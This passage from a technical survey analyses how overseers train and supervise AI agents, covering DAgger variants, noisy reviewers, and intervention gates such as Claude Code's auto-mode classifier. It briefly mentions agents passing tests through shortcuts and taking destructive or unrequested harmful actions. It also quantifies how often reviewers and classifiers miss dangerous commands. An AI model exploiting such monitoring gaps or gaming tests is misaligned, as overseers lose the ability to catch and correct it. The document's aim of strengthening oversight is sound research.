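The grades can also be low for the wrong reason. *TCOD* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied on-policy distillation to ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores with up to 30 turns per task. After training, a 1.7-billion-parameter agent with a 30-billion-parameter overseer succeeded on only 0.3% of tasks. In related pairs of models, the overseer assigned lower and lower probability to the agent's words as a run went on. Wang and colleagues suggest that the agent reaches states so unfamiliar that the overseer's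 grades stop being reliable, but they acknowledge that the grades could be right and the agent could be doing worse. Whichever explanation is right, the agent's success rate rose to about 24% when it practised on a few turns at first and gradually worked up to whole tasks.

Later methods select the turns to correct. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) adjusts the strength of the overseer's signal at each turn, since early errors can make later grades less reliable. *PivotOPD* (2026) has the overseer mark pivotal mistakes in the agent's run and trains the agent on the corrected action and several recovery turns. *Teacher-Student Gaps Are Not Enough* (2026) strengthens a correction when the overseer's action improves the agent's final result. This brings back some of what the original AggreVaTe measured, which matters because the size of a disagreement may not reflect its effect on the task.

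### A better overseer can make the agent worse

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves that a step of reverse-KL training can lower an agent's score even when the overseer scores higher. The proof uses a construction with three possible outcomes, which for a coding agent could be a good patch worth 1, a partial fix worth 0.5 and a broken patch worth 0.

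| Patch | Agent | Overseer | Change after a small reverse-KL step | Change after a small forward-KL step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (1) | 1% | 40% | +0.07 points | +0.39 points |
| Partial (0.5) | 50% | 0.1% | −1.62 points | −0.50 points |
| Broken (0) | 49% | 59.9% | +1.55 points | +0.11 points |

The agent's average score is 0.26 and the overseer's is 0.40. The overseer almost never writes partial fixes, so the reverse-KL step penalises them heavily. Most of the probability they lose goes to broken patches, because the agent already writes so many, and the agent's average score falls by about 0.007. The forward-KL step changes each probability in proportion to the gap between agent and overseer, and raises the score by about 0.001. These figures use a natural-gradient step of size 0.01, which adjusts the probabilities directly, and real training only approximates such a step.

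Agrawal and colleagues' own method, DistIL, trains with forward KL on the agent's own histories. It also counts later disagreement with the overseer partly against the earlier tokens that led to it. The overseer is a copy of the same model with extra information, such as the log of a failed test or a correct solution. On programming problems, DistIL solved 48.2% on average, compared with 46.7% for a reverse-KL method and 40.5% for reinforcement learning from test results alone. Each problem calls for a single written answer, so these results don't show how well the method works over many turns of tool use.

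DistIL's regret bound has a recoverability term much like u. The bound also grows with a coefficient that depends on how well the agent's and the overseer's states overlap. That coefficient could be enormous for long histories, for the same reason that C was useless in the 100-step example.

### Corrections of a few steps

An overseer who labels only one step has to read the whole history for a single label, while one who finishes the task spends much of their time on states the agent may never reach. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) tests the options in between. An agent first learns from demonstrations, then attempts tasks, and the overseer takes over at a random turn for a limited number of steps. The agent retrains on the demonstrations and these continuations, without any check on whether the continuations succeeded.

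The comparison includes the overseer's work on the original demonstrations. For the search questions and command-line tasks, cost is the estimated price of everything the overseer read and wrote. For the household chores, the comparison uses only the amount of text the overseer wrote. The table shows the shortest takeovers that clearly improved on the initial agent and at least matched the best result from demonstrations alone.

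| Task | Length of takeover | Gain over the best demonstration-only agent (95% interval) | Saving in overseer cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered with a search tool | 2 steps | 0.5 points (0.1 to 0.9) | 20% |
| Command-line tasks | 3 steps | 5.4 points (0.4 to 10.4) | 83% |
| Household chores | To the end | 1.1 points (−1.5 to 3.8) | 5% |

On the command-line tasks, three-step takeovers led to scores 7.8 points higher than one-step takeovers did, and added only 11% to the total cost. A model or human overseer has to read the full history before the first step but can reuse most of that work for the next. The additional steps also show the agent how to follow through on a correction.

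Overseers can save more labelling effort by labelling only the runs that failed. This cut their effort by 30% on the search questions and 42% on the household chores. Accuracy was 0.5 points lower on the search questions, with no clear change on the chores. The method needs an automatic way to tell which runs failed, and it doesn't protect the task in progress because it checks for failure only after the run ends.

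Short takeovers also outperformed on-policy distillation on chores in unfamiliar simulated houses. They brought an agent to 77.2% success with 0.67 hours of GPU time, while distillation reached at most 72.9% in 9.9 hours. All of these results come from a single round of corrections, so they don't show whether a second round would reveal new mistakes or mostly the same ones.

### From model overseers to people

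The model overseers answered as many queries as the training required. Li and colleagues' five rounds contained 2,560 runs. At 40 turns per run and a minute per label, a reviewer would need about 1,700 hours to label them. The command-line experiment required an amount of labeling closer to what people could do. Its 760 takeovers of up to three steps contain at most 2,280 actions, which would take up to 38 hours to label at the same rate, plus the time to read 760 partial histories. But the agent had already learned from 1,520 demonstrations, and a model's labels usually include written reasoning as well as a command. A reviewer who typed only the command would teach the agent less about why that command was right.

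The coding agents were also weaker than their overseers, so a correction usually showed them something better. Some evidence suggests that an agent can overtake its overseer. In Wang and colleagues' tests, one agent solved 20.7% of 121 hard household tasks, compared with 6.6% for the overseer. But the researchers chose those tasks because the overseer kept failing them, which favours the agent. On ordinary tasks in unfamiliar houses, the best agent led by only about 2 points. We can learn little from these results about a reviewer who oversees an agent that is better at the work.

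Automatic tests measured whether the coding agents had succeeded. Training with short takeovers doesn't require such tests, so it can be used for work that nobody can score automatically. The reported gains still depend on the tests, and would include any success achieved through a shortcut that the tests don't catch.

None of these studies measured harm while the agent was learning. With Li and colleagues' schedule and 40 turns per run, the agent would take nearly 29,000 actions during training. If one in 10,000 were destructive, there would be about three destructive actions, and the final success rate wouldn't show them. The overseer was already labelling every turn, so it could also have flagged actions whose damage it couldn't repair, giving a first estimate of how often they occur.

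## Overseers who make mistakes

An agent can satisfy every guarantee so far and still copy its overseer's mistakes. The damage depends on the kind of mistake. If a reviewer knows the right command but occasionally types the wrong one, more labels can cancel out the errors. More labels can't correct for a reviewer who wrongly believes that a certain security check is redundant, because that reviewer will approve its removal every time. A reviewer who rarely errs in their own work may still misjudge step 60 of an unfamiliar run when the agent took the first 59 steps. In that case, asking for labels on the agent's own states can even increase the number of wrong labels.

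### Random slips

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, model an overseer who knows the right policy but slips. Write π° for the right policy. At each step, the overseer follows π° with probability 1 − η and otherwise picks an action from a noise policy ν:

π* = (1 − η)π° + ην

The agent's goal is to do as well as π°, the overseer without the slips. This is harder than matching the overseer with the slips included, which demonstrations can be enough to achieve even on long tasks.

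Suppose two candidate policies for the coding agent are identical until step 100, where one runs the full test suite and the other submits the patch untested, and that any earlier mistake breaks the project beyond repair. With η = 5%, a demonstration reaches step 100 without a mistake with probability 0.95^99, so only about one in 160 contains any information about the choice. If the choice came at step 300, only one in 4.6 million would. If the agent does the task instead, it takes the first 99 steps itself, and an overseer's mistake spoils one label without affecting the rest of the run. At step 100 the overseer gives the right label at least 95% of the time, so a few runs are enough to choose between the policies.

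The theorems measure success by h, the squared Hellinger distance between the agent's runs and those of a slip-free overseer. If π° takes one definite action in each state, the agent's extra cost is at most of order Rh, where R is the largest total cost of a task. Suppose that the learner knows η and ν and that every candidate policy takes definite actions. The number of demonstrations that guarantees a distance of h is then of order

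(1 − η)^−(T+2) × ln|Π| / h

Sriraman and colleagues use a construction like the one above to prove that every offline method needs exponentially many demonstrations in the worst case. Their interactive algorithm, NAIL, has a weighted mixture of the candidate policies do the task, as STAGGER does, and allows for the known slips when it updates the weights. The number of runs it needs is of order

T² × ln|Π| / ((1 − η)² h²)

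This second result also covers policies that choose actions at random. The table compares the main factors for η = 5%.

| Horizon T | Offline: (1 − η)^−(T+2) | Interactive: T² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 100 |
| 100 | 187 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 32,000 | 40,000 |
| 300 | 5.3 million | 90,000 |

At T = 100 the interactive bound is the weaker one, and the factors cross only a little above T = 200. The interactive bound also has h² in the denominator where the offline bound has h, which moves the crossing point to about 260 steps for h = 0.1 and 314 for h = 0.01. For a reviewer with a 5% slip rate, the interactive bound is therefore the stronger of the two only on tasks of several hundred steps. Slips hardly affect offline learning when the overseer makes far fewer than one per task; at η = 0.1% and T = 100, for example, the offline factor is only 1.1.

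The exponential growth also depends on mistakes that ruin the rest of the demonstration. A reviewer who notices a wrong command and undoes it at the next step still produces a useful record, which also shows the agent how to recover.

### When task length stops mattering

Under stricter conditions, the number of interactive runs doesn't depend on T at all. The right policy must belong to the class and take one definite action in every state, as must all its rivals. The slips must also be spread out, so that the noise policy never gives any single action a probability above some limit b. Finally, the slip rate must be at most α, where

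α(1 + b) < 1

The learner needs to know α and b, but not the actual slip rate or noise policy. The last condition is the same as αb < 1 − α, which means the right label is more common than any single wrong one. If b = 0.1, the overseer could slip on as many as 90% of steps, because the wrong labels would be spread over many actions while the right ones would all match.

The algorithm for this case, NAILGUN, gives each policy a weight and has the agent take the action backed by the most total weight. After each run, it multiplies a policy's weight by a fixed factor for every label the policy matches. On average, the correct policy gains weight relative to the others wherever they differ, and any run in which the agent makes a mistake shrinks the others' relative weight by a constant proportion, regardless of the run's length.

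Let α = 5%, b = 0.1 and |Π| = one million. The proof then implies that after about 3,400 runs, a randomly chosen version of the agent has at most a 1% chance of departing from the slip-free overseer anywhere in a task. Without slips, the figure is about 2,800, so slips add about a fifth. But the overseer labels every step of every run, which means 340,000 labels when T = 100. The amount of supervision is therefore independent of task length only if it is counted in runs, and a human reviewer would need a way to label far fewer steps.

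### Two tests with noisy overseers

Sriraman and colleagues tested the idea on a small language model that adds 31 digits modulo 7 and writes down the running total after each one. In the noisy condition, the overseer replaced each total with a random digit 20% of the time. Once a random digit differed from the correct total, every later total was random. Only about three demonstrations in 1,000 were correct throughout.

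Behaviour cloning and two standard forms of on-policy distillation learned nothing useful from three million examples. Two variants of on-policy distillation, both based on the theory, reached perfect accuracy. In these variants, the agent always wrote its most probable digit instead of drawing one at random. This matters because a random error by the agent made all the overseer's later responses meaningless.

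The second test used grade-school maths problems. The overseer was a Gemma 3 model with one billion parameters, and the student had 270 million. The researchers added noise by raising the overseer's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The overseer solved 60% of the problems at temperature 1 and none at temperature 4. Behaviour cloning and standard distillation from the noisy overseer lowered the student's score from 9% to 0%. A version in which the student wrote its most probable words still scored above 9%.

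The method that learned from an overseer with a score of zero used the overseer's probability for each word, which makes its success less surprising. A higher temperature flattens these probabilities without changing their order, so the right word can still rank first. A human reviewer, by contrast, supplies only the word or command they chose. The addition test is closer to human oversight in this respect, since one of its successful methods learned from single sampled labels.

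### Systematic error

Repeated labels correct for slips only if the developer can tell a slip from a considered choice. Suppose that in one kind of state the reviewer restarts the server 90% of the time and waits 10% of the time. The reviewer might always intend to restart but sometimes slip, or might wait on purpose in those cases. Sriraman and colleagues use an example of this form to show that no amount of data can distinguish the two when the noise is unknown, so the developer has to assume one or the other.

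The problem is worse when the usual label is wrong. Let δ be the fraction of states the agent visits in which the overseer's label differs from the right action. (Earlier bounds used δ for the chance that a guarantee fails.) If the agent disagrees with the overseer in a fraction ε of those states, it takes the wrong action in at most ε + δ of them, because it acts correctly whenever it matches a correct label.

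The handover argument behind the uTε bound works for any reference policy. With π° taking over instead of the overseer, it gives

J(π) ≤ J(π°) + uT(ε + δ)

where u is now the largest extra cost of one wrong action if π° acts from then on. More data and a better model can reduce ε to zero, but the term uTδ remains. For δ = 2%, u = 2 and T = 100, it is 4. An agent with ε = 0.5% has a bound of 5, and even perfect imitation can only lower it to 4.

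The agent can actually perform this badly. If the reviewer endorses a useless edit at two steps of a 100-step task, and each edit wastes one step to make and another to revert, an agent that copies the reviewer perfectly loses four steps per task. The problem would not appear in the training records, because the agent and reviewer always agree.

To estimate δ, someone other than the reviewer has to check a sample of labels. If a careful second review finds ten mistakes in 500, the estimate is 2% with a 95% interval from about 1% to 3.6%, so uTδ could be between 2 and 7. The second reviewer must not share the first one's false beliefs, because if both learned the same outdated rule, they will agree on labels that are wrong.

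The extra effort of interaction may also bring less benefit when a weaker overseer provides the labels. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026) compared experts that had different amounts of information about a planning problem. Data aggregation clearly lowered costs when the expert had full information, but it improved only marginally on ordinary demonstrations for two experts that had less.

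### Error that grows on the agent's states

The calculation above uses a single error rate, but δ depends on which steps the overseer is reviewing. A reviewer might be right on 99% of the steps in a repair they planned themselves, but on only 90% in a history full of the agent's edits, abandoned ideas and confident but wrong summaries. With u = 2 and T = 100, uTδ is 2 in the first case and 20 in the second.

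Data aggregation collects labels on the agent's states because demonstrations don't cover them. The overseer has the least experience in those states, and the labels there are wrong at the second rate. In the earlier example, behaviour cloning with an error rate of 0.001 on the reviewer's states had a bound of T²ε = 10. If the reviewer makes no mistakes in their own work but mislabels 5% of the agent's states, uTδ alone is 10, and data aggregation no longer has the better guarantee.

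This problem can be easy to miss in the usual bound, J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε, because J(π*) is the overseer's total cost on their own runs, which may be very low. The weakness appears in u instead, as it did when a reviewer took over and accepted the agent's false diagnosis of the date parser. One way to detect it is to have reviewers finish some of the agent's runs, and to compare the results with their usual work.

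In the addition test's condition without slips, the overseer was always right as long as the running totals so far were right, but its labels were random after the agent made an error. Behaviour cloning learned fastest, because the demonstrations never left the states where the overseer was right. One standard form of on-policy distillation stayed near chance, and learned the task only when the agent wrote its most probable digits and so made fewer random errors. The test shows that such a weakness can have this effect, but not how common the weakness is, because the researchers built it into the overseer.

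A reviewer can reduce the number of bad labels by labelling a run only up to the point where they lose track of it, or by repairing the project before the agent continues. But both methods also remove some of the long stretches off course that the agent most needs to learn to recover from.

### How well people and models judge long runs

In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), pairs of trained experts labelled 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs as helpful, neutral or harmful, and agreed on 89.1% of them. When two experts disagree, at least one is wrong, so if every step has one right label, the average expert was wrong on at least 5.4% of steps. For a monitor that learned from an expert with that error rate, uTδ would be about 11 when u = 2 and T = 100.

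Conditions in that study were favourable. Most runs had fewer than 16 steps, and the experts could consult official solutions and labels from three language models. A separate group working without the model labels matched the final labels on 84% of steps. The labelling rules also helped, since every step that depended on an earlier error counted as harmful until the agent corrected the error.

*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) used longer runs, with 1,373 steps in 50 failed attempts. Three trained annotators had to give evidence for every error they marked. Their kappa was 0.54, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Fan and colleagues' experts reached 0.77, though the two studies used different labels and slightly different versions of the statistic.

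Whole runs seem easier to judge. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students judged whether computer-use agents had fully completed their tasks. Two annotators working independently agreed on 89% to 99% of runs, depending on the agent, with kappas from 0.77 to 0.88. They had a checklist for each task, but many real assignments don't come with one.

A reviewer can know that a run failed without knowing which step to correct. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced errors back to where they entered a run and found that the step a person picks as decisive often comes after that point. In the coding example, a reviewer might correct the edit to the date parser at step 13 and leave the false diagnosis at step 12 unlabelled. The agent would learn not to make that edit, but not how to check a diagnosis. The information needed to do better is often available, since 72%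 of failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure. In 88% of those cases, no agent acted on it.

Reviewers may make some of these mistakes because they have little time. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) reports that reviewers spent 8 to 12 minutes on each run. In *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026), reviewers spent 212.5 hours checking 850 recordings of desktop work against instructions, an average of 15 minutes each. The median recording has 121 steps, which leaves about seven seconds per step. Labeling every step in a recording of that length would take about two hours at a minute per label.

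Models have similar difficulties as reviewers. The best of the 20 models that Fan and colleagues tested labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error, or its absence, in only 65.8% of runs. The models tended to call steps helpful when they weren't. Weaker models also lost more accuracy on harder tasks. A 4-billion-parameter model's success at finding the first error fell from 59% on questions about Wikipedia to 29% on open-ended research with several tools.

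Lù and colleagues tested whether models can tell a correct run from one that departed slightly from the instructions. In one example, the instructions asked for a logo with a triangle, and the person drew a pentagon, then coloured and exported it as requested. On the harder part of the test, the best model, GPT-5.5, accepted 72% of the correct runs and rejected 90% of the incorrect ones. On the easier part, it averaged 93% across the two kinds of run. The harder part consists of cases that three other models often got wrong, so scores on it understate accuracy on ordinary work. Newer models may also do better.

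None of these studies compares reviewers' accuracy on their own work with their accuracy on an agent's. Lù and colleagues' recordings all come from people, so they test the effects of length and attention to detail but not of the strange histories that agents produce. The results make a δ of several per cent plausible for step labels on long runs, but a developer would have to measure how much δ rises with a particular agent.

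### Labels that record cost

If people judge results more reliably than steps, a label could record what an action leads to. In AggreVaTe, from Ross and Bagnell's 2014 paper, the label is the cost-to-go, the total cost from an action to the end of the task if the overseer takes all the later steps. In each training run, the agent works until a randomly chosen step and tries an action. The overseer then finishes the task, and the developer records the cost-to-go. The next agent trains on all the records so far to choose actions with a low cost-to-go.

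Suppose the coding agent is in a state where the reviewer would run the tests.

| Agent's action | Cost if the overseer finishes | Loss under DAgger | Excess cost under AggreVaTe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspect the change first, at no extra cost | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Edit the wrong file | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Delete the only copy of a database | 60 | 1 | 55 |

DAgger treats the last three actions as equally wrong. AggreVaTe ignores the harmless difference and gives the deletion most of the weight. Let ε_c be the lowest average excess cost per step that any single policy in the class could have achieved over all the rounds. With a no-regret learner and enough rounds, the guarantee approaches

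J(π) ≤ J(π*) + Tε_c

This bound has no u because ε_c already includes the damage each action does. If an agent's only mistake is editing the wrong file on 1% of steps, its extra cost is 100 × 0.01 × 2 = 2.

The overseer can also estimate the cost of an action instead of finishing the task. A reviewer who can't write the correct patch might still see that an edit has set the project back by ten steps. However, the estimates have to be good. If each can be off by up to x in either direction, the action with the lowest estimate may have a true cost 2x higher than the best one, which adds up to 2xT over a task. With T = 100, errors of half a step could add 100 steps. In practice, many errors would do less harm because only differences between actions matter, so a reviewer who underestimates every option by ten steps still ranks them correctly.

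AggreVaTe also assumes that someone can observe the costs. Viano and colleagues point out that an interactive learner that sees only the expert's actions has no direct way to estimate them. Even where tests or users reveal the cost, each run gives only one example, and at T = 100 the overseer takes about 50 steps to produce it. Ten thousand examples therefore require about 500,000 steps of the overseer's work, compared with 10,000 labels under DAgger. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first, then refining the result with cost-to-go labels.

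A more basic assumption is that the agent can eventually act about as well as the overseer. Ross and Bagnell describe a choice between a short, narrow road beside cliffs and a longer, safe one. The expert drives the narrow road easily, so the expert's cost-to-go there is low, and the agent learns to take it. If no policy the agent can learn stays on that road, the agent drives off the edge, even though it could have managed the safe road. A coding agent could likewise learn to start an ambitious rewrite that only the reviewer could finish.

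A variant in the same paper better suits an overseer who can judge results but can't do the task. The agent's current version finishes each run, so the cost reflects what the agent can do, and the overseer only has to assess the outcome. The starting states come from a source the developer chooses, such as the overseer's own work. The guarantee covers only policies that visit nearly the same states as that source. The penalty for a mismatch is the product of T, the largest cost-to-go, and the average distance between the two state distributions. With T = 100 and a largest cost-to-go of 100, even a distance of 0.001 adds a penalty of 10.

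Judgements of outcomes can be systematically wrong too. In Lù and colleagues' tests, model judges identified unwanted side effects less often than any other type of failure. One judge approved a run that had completed the requested project work but also posted a message to a channel for all staff. If a cost label doesn't account for that message, training won't discourage the agent from sending it.

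## Gates that decide when the overseer steps in

An overseer who has to label every step soon runs out of time, so most real supervision uses a gate to determine when control or a question passes to the overseer. In human-gated control, the overseer watches the agent and decides when to take over. In agent-gated control, which the robotics literature calls "robot-gated", a program runs alongside the agent and calls the overseer when some measure of danger gets too high. In both cases, the overseer responds to only some of the agent's steps, and the rest go ahead without a label.

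### Letting the overseer decide

*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) sets out the standard human-gated method. The agent works until the overseer judges that it has entered an unsafe state. The overseer then takes sole control, returning it to the agent once the task is back in a safe state. Only the overseer's actions during these recoveries are added to the training data.

The method gives the overseer long stretches of control because people act worse without feedback on their actions. In the original DAgger, the car may not respond to the overseer's steering because it carries out the agent's action instead. If control switches back and forth at random, the wheel seems to lag, and drivers start to overcorrect.

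Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. In a short test on a real vehicle, the HG-DAgger policy never collided or left the road. The DAgger policy collided once and left the road once, while behaviour cloning collided once and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that these counts are too small to support firm conclusions, but HG-DAgger also did better in simulation. The method requires an overseer who watches constantly and can react quickly.

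### How closely people watch coding agents

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission to take individual actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands.

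A controlled study gives more direct evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so developers at work may be more careful. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for the general problem of people no longer paying close attention to what they approve.

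Experienced users move away from approving individual steps. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that newer users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns to about 9%, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Anthropic interprets this as a switch to watching the agent and stepping in when needed, much as in HG-DAgger. Alternatively, more actions may go wrong when nobody approves them first, so users have more to interrupt. The data show when users acted, but not how much they watched.

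Human supervision also seems less common on harder tasks. In a sample of actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, some form of human involvement was visible for 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Claude itself made these classifications, and the companies may have had checks that Anthropic couldn't see.

Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans have used an automated gate by default. A classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the tester study, regardless of session length. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that this is better than constant approval requests but points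 out that it still lets 11% through.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users had chosen their own mode, so differences in users and their tasks may explain part of the gap.

### Gates that predict a mistake

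Automated gates began in robotics with a prediction of disagreement. In SafeDAgger, the method that Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, introduced, a classifier looks at the state and predicts whether

‖π(s) − π*(s)‖² > τ

The classifier predicts whether the agent's action would differ from the overseer's by more than a threshold τ. If so, the overseer takes the step and the developer keeps the label. The classifier must work without asking the overseer, so it learns from states the overseer has already labelled. In a racing simulator, the agent drove the test tracks without fault after three rounds, and it learned faster than a DAgger agent given the same number of labels from randomly chosen states. The overseer was a program that knew the exact position of every car, so the test gives no evidence about human attention.

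With a single threshold, control can switch back and forth repeatedly when the prediction stays near τ. *LazyDAgger* therefore uses two thresholds. The overseer takes over when the prediction rises above the higher one and hands back control only when it falls below the lower one. On three simulated tasks, this reduced the number of handovers by 60% on average compared with SafeDAgger, with no loss in performance.

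The right size for the threshold depends on the situation. A small steering error is harmless on an open road and dangerous beside a wall. Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, added a second condition based on doubt. They trained several neural networks on the same data and measured the variance σ² of their actions. The agent may act only if

‖ā − a*‖² ≤ τ and σ² ≤ χ

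where ā is the networks' average action, a* is the overseer's and χ is the limit on doubt. The second condition rests on an assumption that careful overseers avoid danger, so states unlike those in their records are more likely to be dangerous. On a simulated running robot, doubt alone trained a better agent than disagreement alone at the same level of safety, and combining the two made training safer still.

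This rule saves the overseer little time, because it compares the agent's action with the overseer's own whenever doubt is low. *CubeDAgger* (2025) describes the overseer as supplying an action at every step, so one is at least ready when the gate fires. Doubt also misses errors that all the networks share. If they learned the same false rule from the same data, they agree with one another and σ² stays low.

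Familiar states can be dangerous too, such as when a robot brings a fork close to someone's mouth. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) therefore calls the overseer if a state is either novel or risky. Novelty is again the variance across several networks, and risk is one minus an estimate of the agent's chance of finishing the task from that state. The overseer hands back control once risk is low and the agent's proposed action is close to the overseer's own.

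ThriftyDAgger users set a budget, such as 1% of steps, instead of choosing the thresholds themselves. The method then sets each threshold so that 1% of past states exceed it. A state that exceeds either threshold triggers a request, so the actual rate can approach 2%. In a user study, ten people supervised three simulated robots while playing a concentration game. The robots did 80% better than with the next best gate, and the people did 58% better at their game.

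Hoque and colleagues also give a formula for the burden on the overseer. If C is the number of interventions per task, L the time lost in switching and I the number of actions per intervention, the burden is

C × (L + I)

For a code reviewer, most of L is reading. Suppose understanding the history takes the reviewer as much time as 20 steps of work, and the reviewer then takes three steps. Five interventions take as much time as 5 × (20 + 3) = 115 steps, more than doing the 100-step task from the start. A gate that calls the reviewer once for a longer correction can therefore take less of the reviewer's time than one that calls often for short corrections.

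### Gates since 2025

More recent gates rely less on doubt. In one driving run in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), the car ahead turned suddenly and a person would have taken over, but the doubt measure didn't trigger a request. In another run, it triggered one on a curve the agent could handle. The paper's gate learns from past interventions instead. In states where the overseer intervened, it learns a score of −1 for the overseer's action and +1 for the agent's action if the two still differ. Training also spreads these scores to earlier steps, so the gate can request help before a mistake. As the agent improves, fewer of its actions score high enough to trigger a request. Compared with ThriftyDAgger, the method improved takeover cost and learning efficiency by 40%.

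*TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl and colleagues, 2025) replaces the learned classifier with a "tube", computed from the overseer's recorded runs, which contains the states that the overseer is likely to be in at each moment. The gate calls the overseer when the agent strays too far from the tube's centre. This led to fewer handovers than earlier gates on simulated movement tasks. However, the gate depends on how far through the task the agent is, which would be hard to determine for a coding agent because it can do the same work in many different orders.

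*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026), the most recent of these methods, uses a gate that tracks progress. A general-purpose model watches a robot and estimates how much of the task it has completed, and the gate fires if the estimate drops sharply or stops rising. The gate needs no access to the agent's internals and no adjustment when the agent is retrained, which removes a problem that most earlier gates share. On each of four simulated tasks, its best setting reached a balanced accuracy of at least 96%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failed runs the gate flagged and the share of successful runs it left alone.

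That score counts a flag raised at any point in a failed run, so the paper also measures how early the gate fires. For a coding agent, a progress gate might well catch 20 steps spent on the wrong module, but it would be a poor defence against deleting a database, because progress drops only after the deletion.

### Why the DAgger proof does not carry over

Zhang and Cho write that SafeDAgger inherits much of DAgger's guarantee if τ gradually rises until the agent takes every step. *RLIF* similarly describes the regret bound as unchanged when a person chooses when to intervene. Both statements need qualifying because DAgger's proof assumes the overseer labels every state in a run.

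The overseer labels only the steps that the gate flags. If the gate flags 5% of the coding agent's steps, training can eliminate disagreement on those steps while leaving the agent's behaviour on the other 95% untested. A regret bound still holds, but it limits only the loss on labelled states. Raising τ in SafeDAgger makes this worse. The algorithm keeps labels only for states that the classifier flags, so once τ is high enough for the agent to take every step, no new labels arrive. In HG-DAgger, labels begin when the human takes over, so the earlier step that caused the problem often has none.

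A takeover also changes which states follow. A run under the gate is identical to one by the agent alone until the first takeover, after which the two can differ completely. If the overseer takes over in a share q of runs, the agent's error rate can be up to q higher when it works alone than on the states it reached with help. DAgger removes this gap by letting the overseer's share of control shrink to zero, but a gate keeps handing control to the overseer for as long as the agent needs help. If takeovers happen in 30% of runs, the agent's error rate alone could be 30 percentage points higher, which is too loose a bound to be useful.

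This second problem disappears if the gate stays in place after training, because the states that matter are then the ones the agent and overseer produce together. The missing labels are still a problem.

### The cost of errors the gate misses

Suppose the gate stays in place, and let π be the combined policy, which includes the agent, the gate and whatever the overseer does when called. A step is wrong if it differs from the overseer's careful choice. The handover argument behind the uTε bound also applies to π, so the total extra cost is at most u times the expected number of wrong steps.

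Every wrong step falls into one of two groups. Let ε_seen be the share of all steps that the gate flagged but that still went ahead wrongly, and let m be the share that were wrong and went ahead without a flag. Then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uT(ε_seen + m)

Both shares refer to states that the combined policy reaches. Suppose the coding agent proposes 1,000 steps over ten tasks, 20 of the steps are wrong, and the gate flags 15 of those. The gate misses the other five, so m = 5/1,000 = 0.5%, while ε_seen depends on what the reviewer does about the flags. In the table, each reviewer response is a separate set of runs with the same counts, and T = 100.

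| Response to the 15 flagged errors | ε_seen | m | Bound for u = 2 | Bound for u = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 go ahead anyway | 1.5% | 0.5% | 4 | 200 (no guarantee) |
| The reviewer corrects 12 and approves 3 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.6 | 80 |
| The reviewer corrects all 15 | 0% | 0.5% | 1 | 50 |

Even a perfect reviewer can't bring the bound below uTm, and neither can training on the flagged steps. That training may reduce ε_seen to zero, and the developer's records will then show no errors, but five steps in 1,000 may still be wrong.

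The tester study shows how much the gate can matter for rare, severe errors. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous enough to ruin the whole task, so u = 100. If a classifier misses 11% of these, m is 0.011% and the bound is 1.1. If reviewers miss 86.4%, as the testers did, the bound is 8.6. Both miss rates come from planted commands that were clearly dangerous, and either gate would probably miss subtler errors more often.

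### Checking steps that nobody flagged

The gate's own records can't provide m, because they contain no labels for the steps it let through. A random audit can. The reviewer draws unflagged steps at random and checks each one carefully. If m were 1%, the chance of finding nothing wrong in 300 random checks would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A clean audit of 300 steps therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that m is at most about 1%. (Strictly, the limit applies to the error rate among unflagged steps, which is slightly larger than m.)

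At a minute per check, this takes five hours, and with u = 2 and T = 100 it limits the missed errors' contribution to 2. The limit is inversely proportional to the number of checks, so showing that m is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean checks, or 50 hours. Even then, for a task with u = 100 and the same T, missed errors could contribute up to 10.

m can be above zero even if the audit finds no errors. In the example with five missed errors per 1,000 steps, 300 checks have a 22% chance of finding none. If the audit finds one error, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%.

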